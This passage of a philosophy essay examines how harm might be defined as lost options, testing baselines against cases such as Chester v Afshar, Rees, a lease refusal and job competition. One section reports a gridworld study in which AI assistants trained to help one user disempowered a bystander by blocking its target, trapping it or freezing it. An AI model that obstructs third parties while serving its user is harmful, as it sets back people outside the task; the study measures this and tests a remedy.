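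The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, took a different approach in *Chester v. Afshar* (2004). A surgeon, Mr Afshar, failed to warn Ms Chester of a small and unavoidable risk of an operation. He operated carefully, but she suffered the injury he should have warned her about. She accepted that, if warned, she would have consulted further and still had the operation at a later date. The judges voted three to two to award her damages for the whole physical injury. One of them called this a "narrow and modest departure" from the usual rules about causation, as quoted in Global Health Rights, a database of health judgments.

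It is hard to say whether the surgeon's silence caused her injury. Suppose that each operation has a 1 per cent risk, and that chance on the day decides who is injured. The silence didn't increase her risk, since if warned she would have faced the same 1 per cent later. But she was injured this time, and on another date she would have had a 99 per cent chance of escaping injury. The counterfactual comparative account then implies that the silence very probably harmed her physically. If the danger came from something about her own body, however, the operation would have injured her on any date, and a warning would not have prevented the injury.

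Tsachi Keren-Paz, a professor of private law at Keele, agrees with Lord Bingham, one of the two dissenting judges, that the silence did not cause the injury. Keren-Paz concludes that the award makes sense only as a way of protecting Ms Chester's choice. If so, it was far too large, because the court set damages for a lost choice at the amount for a physical injury. The Israeli court in *Daaka* seems more consistent, since it awarded damages for the lost choice and not for the shoulder injury.

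### Losing the life one had planned

Both patients had suffered a physical injury, and neither wanted anything very different from what the doctors did. Karina Rees, however, did want something very different. She had a severe and progressive visual disability, felt unable to carry out the ordinary duties of a mother, and asked to be sterilised. The surgeon performed the operation negligently, and she gave birth to a healthy son.

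In *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), the disabled mother of a healthy boy claimed the cost of bringing him up. All seven judges in the House of Lords reaffirmed that the parents of a healthy child can't recover this cost. They divided four to three over how the rule applied to a disabled mother, according to a case note in the *Journal of Social Welfare & Family Law* (2004). The majority awarded her £15,000, a standard sum that every parent in such a case would receive on top of damages for the pregnancy and birth.

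Lord Bingham said that Ms Rees had lost "the opportunity to live her life in the way that she wished and planned", a description an option theorist would recognise. He gave the examples of a single mother counting the days until her children are old enough for her to work longer hours, and a woman with a burning ambition to start a new career or resume an old one. Both lose something like what Wall calls a vital option.

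The judges also refused to weigh the joys of parenthood against its burdens, because they thought the result would be speculation. A welfare theorist has to make that comparison to decide whether Ms Rees was worse off overall, and she may have been happier with her son than she would have been without him. An option-based definition seems to have a real advantage here, because it lets the judges recognise her loss without making the comparison. On that definition, she lost the life she had planned even if she came to prefer the one she had.

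But it is unclear whether the £15,000 was for a harm. Lord Bingham wrote that it would mark "the injury and loss", but also that it was not meant as compensation and would give some recognition of the wrong. A fixed sum suits a wrong better than a harm, since a woman who loses a career receives the same amount as one whose plans hardly change.

The Court of Appeal refused to extend the idea in *Shaw v Kovac* (2017). An 86-year-old man had died after an operation, and he had not been properly told about its risks. Both sides accepted that he would have refused the operation if he had known them. The trial judge awarded his estate about £15,592, including £5,500 for pain, suffering and loss of amenity, and the estate asked for another £50,000 for his loss of autonomy. Even the estate's lawyers accepted that no court had ever made such an award in a personal injury case, according to *Case of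 note* by NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service.

Keren-Paz explains that the court considered an additional award unnecessary because doctors' duty to inform patients already rests on the patients' right to autonomy. It also saw no justification for paying a patient whose operation was a complete success, or one who would have agreed to it anyway. This reasoning comes close to denying compensation to any patient who loses only a choice. But Keren-Paz points out that the court didn't need to settle this to decide the case, and that counsel had not argued the point well. The judges also suspected that the £50,000 was really for the five years of life the man had lost, and a 1982 law prevents estates from claiming for lost years.

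### Should lost autonomy count as damage?

Purshouse (2015), in *Should Lost Autonomy be Recognised as Actionable Damage in Medical Negligence Cases?*, concludes that it should not. If courts accept lost autonomy as damage, they won't be able to limit claims for it to failed sterilisations and undisclosed risks. Such claims would also fit badly with the rest of negligence law, which restricts claims for psychiatric injury and purely financial loss. For example, a builder who carelessly cuts off a factory's electricity generally doesn't have to pay for the profits its owner loses while the machines are idle, so it would be strange if he had to compensate the workers for disrupting their afternoon plans.

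Purshouse also defends the counterfactual comparative account. On that account, a patient whose operation goes well and who would have agreed to it anyway has suffered no harm, unless deciding for herself is good for her in itself.

The best reply is that only some lost choices should count. Keren-Paz distinguishes people who lose only the opportunity to agree to something, like Ms Chester, from people who end up in a situation they would have rejected, like Ms Rees. The second group have lost more and should receive more, although the courts awarded more to Ms Chester. Keren-Paz would also require that the person had a meaningful choice, was left worse off than before and can't undo the result. The choices protected would be those that express someone's values or significantly affect how they live. The factory workers' afternoon would not meet these conditions.

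*Bhamra v Dubb* shows how a claim for lost autonomy could work outside medicine. A caterer at a wedding in a Sikh temple served a dessert containing eggs, which observant Sikhs don't eat. One guest was allergic to eggs and died, and his widow won damages. The court said the caterer also had a duty not to offend against Sikh religious principles. Keren-Paz infers that the other observant guests could have claimed for lost autonomy, although the eggs did them no physical damage.

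By contrast, Keren-Paz criticises an Israeli decision to compensate a company for lost autonomy after officials refused to renew its import permit. The officials had not given the company a hearing and had given a misleading reason for the refusal. But they were entitled to refuse and would have done so anyway, so the company had no meaningful choice to lose.

These limits largely remove the worry that everyone could sue everyone. But they exclude most losses of options, and whether a loss counts depends partly on how much the choice matters and partly on whether the person had a right to it. A definition of harm with the same limits would again depend on a prior account of what people owe each other, which was Tahzib's objection to Raz.

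It is also doubtful that the uninformed patient lost an option. She could have refused the operation or asked another surgeon about it, but she lacked information that might have given her a reason to do so. A theorist can say that she had fewer options she could see, like the client whose adviser hid the page about government bonds. But if she already knew she could refuse, the surgeon's silence hid only a fact relevant to that option. An award for her lost choice would therefore be weak evidence that losing an option is sufficient for harm.

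McLeod and colleagues mention a more direct test, in which a state forbids members of an ethnic minority to move freely around the country, but some of them would never have left their villages anyway. These villagers have clearly lost options worth having. McLeod and colleagues hold that the law disrespects them without harming them, because it makes no difference to what happens to them.

A villager might answer that she used to stay at home because she liked to, and now she stays because she has to. A welfare theorist who counts choice as part of a good life can say that she has been harmed, as with Foster's Jill. If choice adds nothing to her life, it is hard to see why losing the option harms her in particular. She still has a strong objection to a law that treats her movements as the state's to control because of her ethnic group, and it would be just as strong if she had never wanted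 to go anywhere.

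## Compared with what, and at whose expense

A baker has one loaf left and two customers. If one buys it, the other can't have bread for supper, and if the baker takes it home, neither can. Someone who wins a job takes it away from every other applicant who could have had it. A woman who marries takes an option away from anyone else her husband would have married. The people who lost these options didn't consent, so the plain option view counts all of these as harms. Weighting options by their worth doesn't help, because a job and a spouse are among the most valuable options people have.

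Mill thought that such losses were real but often legitimate. He wrote that people pursuing a legitimate aim can keep others from getting "a good which they had a reasonable hope of obtaining". He thought that bad social institutions cause many of these conflicts, but that some would arise under any institutions. An option theorist who wants to exclude these losses from the definition of harm has to find a baseline against which the winners haven't reduced anyone's options.

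### One lease and three baselines

Suppose a tenant's lease ends on 30 June. She would like to stay, but the landlord declines to renew it because his son needs somewhere to live.

One possible baseline is what the person had before. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues that a person is harmed only if something gets worse for them over time. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a similar view, on which an event harms someone exactly when it causes them to be worse off than before. Losing an option can count as becoming worse off. Feinberg imagined a model whose abductors stop her from entering the Miss America pageant, which she would have won. He thought the abduction left her no worse off than before. Perry replies that she had the opportunity to enter and lost it. Perry would say the same if a stranger had innocently sent her to the wrong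 city, but is less sure that the organisers would have harmed her if they had cancelled the pageant for lack of money.

The tenant could live in the flat in June and can't in July, but her lease never covered July. In June, she had the option of living there in July only if the landlord would have agreed to it. Whether she has lost an option therefore depends on what he would otherwise have done, so comparing her options with those she had in the past requires comparing them with those she would have had in an alternative future.

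Perry sees a similar danger in the case of someone who prevents a sick man from recovering. The man's condition doesn't get worse, so Perry tentatively suggests that the harm is to his body's natural potential to heal. The suggestion works only if we don't count every missed improvement as a lost potential. It also doesn't extend to a tenant whose lease isn't renewed, because she has no natural potential to get it renewed.

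If the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, whether the landlord reduces the tenant's options by refusing to renew her lease depends on what he would have done instead. If he would have renewed it had his son found another flat, the refusal takes away her home. If he would have sold the building to a developer who wanted it empty, the refusal takes away nothing, although she may never learn about the developer.

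The remaining baseline is what was due to her. If the lease settles that, she was entitled to the flat until 30 June, and the landlord took nothing from her by refusing to renew. In a country where tenants have a legal right to renew, the same refusal would harm her. If morality settles it, two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether he harmed her, because one thinks long residence gives a tenant a claim to stay and the other doesn't.

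### Two locks on one door

A cyclist keeps her bicycle in a shared shed. One neighbour padlocks the door from the outside. At the same moment, another bolts it from the inside and then leaves through a hatch. Neither knows about the other. Either lock alone would keep her out, so she would still have been locked out if one of them had stayed at home. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, neither neighbour has reduced her options, yet she can't get her bicycle. Batman's heart attack and the cannonball raised the same problem for defining harm in terms of welfare.

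Perry discusses a real case with this structure, *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), in which two separate fires joined and burned down a house that either alone would have destroyed. Perry holds that whoever started one of the fires harmed the owner, because the house was standing before and both fires caused its destruction. This requires a theory of causation that allows two sufficient causes. Perry prefers one on which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. A closed door and a padlock are enough to keep the cyclist out, and the padlock is a necessary part of that set. The same is true of the bolt, so both neighbours harm her.

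But people can undo a lock, unlike a fire. Suppose the padlock goes on at noon, the bolt goes on at one o'clock, and the padlock comes off at two. The neighbour with the bolt took no option from her at one o'clock, because she already couldn't get in. But from two o'clock, his bolt is the only thing keeping her out. To say the bolt made her worse off, we have to say that at one o'clock she still had the option of fetching her bicycle at two. Whether she did depends on what the neighbour with the padlock was going to do, so the comparison with the past again depends on what would otherwise have happened.

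Measuring harm against what she is owed avoids these problems. Both neighbours owe her access to the shed, so neither can excuse himself by pointing to the other's lock.

### Counting only what is due

One of two ways to bring entitlements into a definition of harm is to require, as Feinberg did, that a setback must be wrongful to count as harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this excludes being driven out of business by a rival's better product.

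Feinberg used fifteen maxims to decide which setbacks are wrongful. Some exclude trivial setbacks, setbacks to wicked interests and setbacks the person consented to. Another excludes the effects of normally harmless conduct on unusually vulnerable people. Tahzib objects that Feinberg doesn't explain what the fifteen have in common or why there shouldn't be twenty. The maxims also don't supply a baseline. Feinberg usually compared the victim's position with what would otherwise have happened, but he used a different comparison for a negligent doctor who improves a patient's condition less than she should. He thought she harms the patient, because the patient is worse off than if she had done her duty. Perry thinks she merely fails to benefit him.

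Raz instead set the baseline at what a person is entitled to. He held that a person suffers harm if someone's act or omission leaves him worse off than he "should then be", even if he is better off than he was. On this view, the doctor harms her patient and the neighbours harm the cyclist, but the customer who buys the last loaf harms nobody, because no one else had a right to it.

The results are attractive, but they imply that a flood can't harm anyone, because a flood has no duties and so can't deny people what is due to them. Yet Perry points out that we naturally speak of people suffering harm in a hurricane. Raz could reply that he was defining only what it is for one person to harm another. The definition would then leave out what an arsonist and a lightning strike have in common when each burns down someone's house.

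### Tahzib's circle

Suppose a tenants' association asks parliament for a right to renew leases, arguing that landlords harm tenants by refusing to renew. If harm means denying people what the law gives them, these refusals harm nobody until parliament passes the law, so the harm can't be a reason to pass it. If harm means denying people what they are morally owed, the association must first show that landlords owe their tenants renewals, and calling the refusals harmful then adds nothing to its argument.

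Tahzib makes the general point with freedom of conscience. People often defend it by saying that thoughts harm nobody. But if harm depends on what people are due, a theory of autonomy or respect must first show that people have a right to their thoughts, and only then can we conclude that the thoughts are harmless. The philosopher David Brink describes harm on this reading as the conclusion of an argument about interference rather than a premise. He rejects the reading as an account of Mill, who gave harm as a reason to interfere.

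On such a definition, a government that makes people wear seat belts could satisfy the harm principle, as the Inquisition could. Tahzib points out that if the government has a duty to protect people from their own weakness of will, it would harm them by not requiring seat belts.

Raz has a good reply to the charge that his reasoning is circular. He starts with people's interest in a valuable, autonomous life, derives duties from that interest, and calls breaches of those duties harms. None of these steps assumes its own conclusion. The harm principle can also still distinguish wrongs that deny someone their due from wrongs that deny nobody anything, and permit coercion only against the first kind. But all of the explanation comes from the duties, so in defending his theory this way, Raz concedes Tahzib's point about harm.

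One could also reply that a concept can be useful without being fundamental. Tahzib mentions biology, whose concepts help us understand living things even if physics and chemistry could in principle replace them. "Harm" might likewise be a convenient word for violations of the few rights that every serious moral theory recognises, such as the right to life. Tahzib answers that people mostly argue about harm where these theories disagree, for example over offensive speech. The theories also disagree about leases, so the word would not help the tenants' association, though it would be convenient for describing a murder.

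### The farmer's interest and the farmer's claim

An option theorist can avoid this circularity by measuring people's losses before asking what anyone owes them. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* gives the example of a family farmer whom the market drives out of business. We can first assess the farmer's interest in being able to farm, then ask whether it is strong enough to support a claim.

If harm is a setback to the interest, it can help explain the claim. Parliament could ask how much tenants lose when landlords refuse to renew, and how much landlords would lose if they had to renew, without first deciding who is entitled to what. This would identify the losses to be weighed, though Wall offers no method for weighing them.

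Wall also considers calling a person's options adequate if they are the best he can have compatible with everybody's fair claims, but he finds this misleading. If keeping family farms going would cost other people too much, the farmer would count as having adequate options even though he could no longer live the life he chose. A definition of harm based on what people are owed hides his loss in the same way. Nobody owed him a market for his milk, so under that definition he has suffered no harm.

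Measuring the farmer's loss first makes ordinary competition harmful again, though it isn't always clear who does the harm. Suppose 10,000 shoppers switch to a supermarket's cheaper milk, and the farm would have closed even if only 5,000 had switched. The farmer would still have lost the farm if any one of them had stayed with him. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, no single shopper has harmed him, although together they have ended his way of life. The supermarket has harmed him if he would have kept the farm without its price cut, but not if another chain would have cut its prices the same week.

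### An assistant with one user and one bystander

The choice of baseline also affected Yang and colleagues' results. They measured how an AI assistant that helps one person affects another, using simulated people on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk by the shortest route to a target square, earn a point on arrival and get a new target. The assistant moves boxes to help the user. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither kind was rewarded for helping the bystander.

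The researchers estimated how much the bystander's next move affected where it would be three steps later. They added these estimates up over 50 steps, giving later ones slightly less weight. If J is the total, the bystander's loss is

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant).

They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. D was greater than zero, which means that the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, in the following percentages of layouts:

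| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 | 96 |

The kind of training made a clear difference only for assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant's estimates of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so that assistant had less to gain from freezing the bystander. The percentages don't measure how often this would happen in an office or a hospital, because the program that generated the layouts was designed to start the user where boxes could trap it, to give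 the assistant something to do.

Assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. One that couldn't pull boxes pushed some towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and waited in it. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box but didn't, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

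Yang and colleagues call this last case disempowerment by omission. It counts as disempowerment because the bystander had more empowerment with the random assistant, which presumably moved the box sometimes by accident. The trained assistant took nothing away compared with the bystander's starting position or a grid with no assistant. If the baseline is what the bystander was owed, we have to decide whether someone who sends a machine into a shared space owes help to strangers who were already stuck there.

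As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts in which people had to collect a key before entering their target squares. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. In 52 per cent of those, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more points and the user significantly fewer.

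Whether the remedy harmed the user also depends on the baseline. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examine closely, the user did worse than with an assistant of their own but better than with the random assistant. The shared assistant therefore didn't disempower the user by the test they apply to bystanders. A person who had paid for their own assistant might still consider the worse result a harm.

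The sum gives both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues see no objective way to choose other weights. They add that the method may be unrealistic with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each can do. Heitzig and Potham's objective would give more protection to whoever has the least power. That rule is reasonable, but it is also a view about how much one person should give up for another.

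### Why no baseline is both neutral and narrow

A baseline is neutral if we can identify it without first deciding what people owe each other. It is narrow if it doesn't count fair competition as harm but still counts theft and fraud. No baseline can be both. Suppose two people apply for a job, and one of them would certainly have got it if the other had stayed away. Her rival might win by giving a better interview or by bribing the interviewer. She loses the same option either way, so to count only the bribe as harm, we must first decide what applicants owe each other.

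Whether the applicant loses the job to fair competition or to a bribe, she had the same prospects before the interview, would otherwise have had the same job, and ends up with the same options. Under a neutral baseline, therefore, either both losses are harms or neither is. If both are, fair competition harms her, and if neither is, a bribe that deprives her of the job does her no harm. A baseline can distinguish the two losses only if it includes the fair hearing she was due.

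A theorist could keep a neutral baseline and count only options that someone takes away by certain means, such as force or deception, which we can often recognise without a theory of what people owe each other. But then whether someone who loses to a rival has been harmed depends on how the rival won as well as on what she lost. The theorist also has to explain why bribery belongs on the list and charm doesn't, and the natural explanation is that she was entitled to a fair hearing, which is a claim about what people owe each other.

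The philosopher Anna Folland thinks defenders of the harm principle can manage without a complete theory of harm, because philosophers who hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it seldom define harm and rely on clear cases instead. Tahzib replies that those philosophers do have to explain the central idea of their principle, the difference between doing and allowing, and that harm is the central idea of the harm principle. Clear cases such as broken bones and stolen purses also don't help us decide about the tenant or the farmer. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that once harm includes more than bodily injury, it is hard to limit the concept without being arbitrary or relying on disputed values.

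An option theorist who insists on neutrality should therefore accept that the honest rival harmed the other applicant. This isn't absurd, since she did lose the job because of him. But a state that used the law to prevent every such harm would have to stop people from applying for jobs that somebody else wants. The theorist needs another principle to decide which harms to permit. That principle can't be based on the size of the applicant's loss, because she loses just as much whether her rival wins with a better interview or a bribe.
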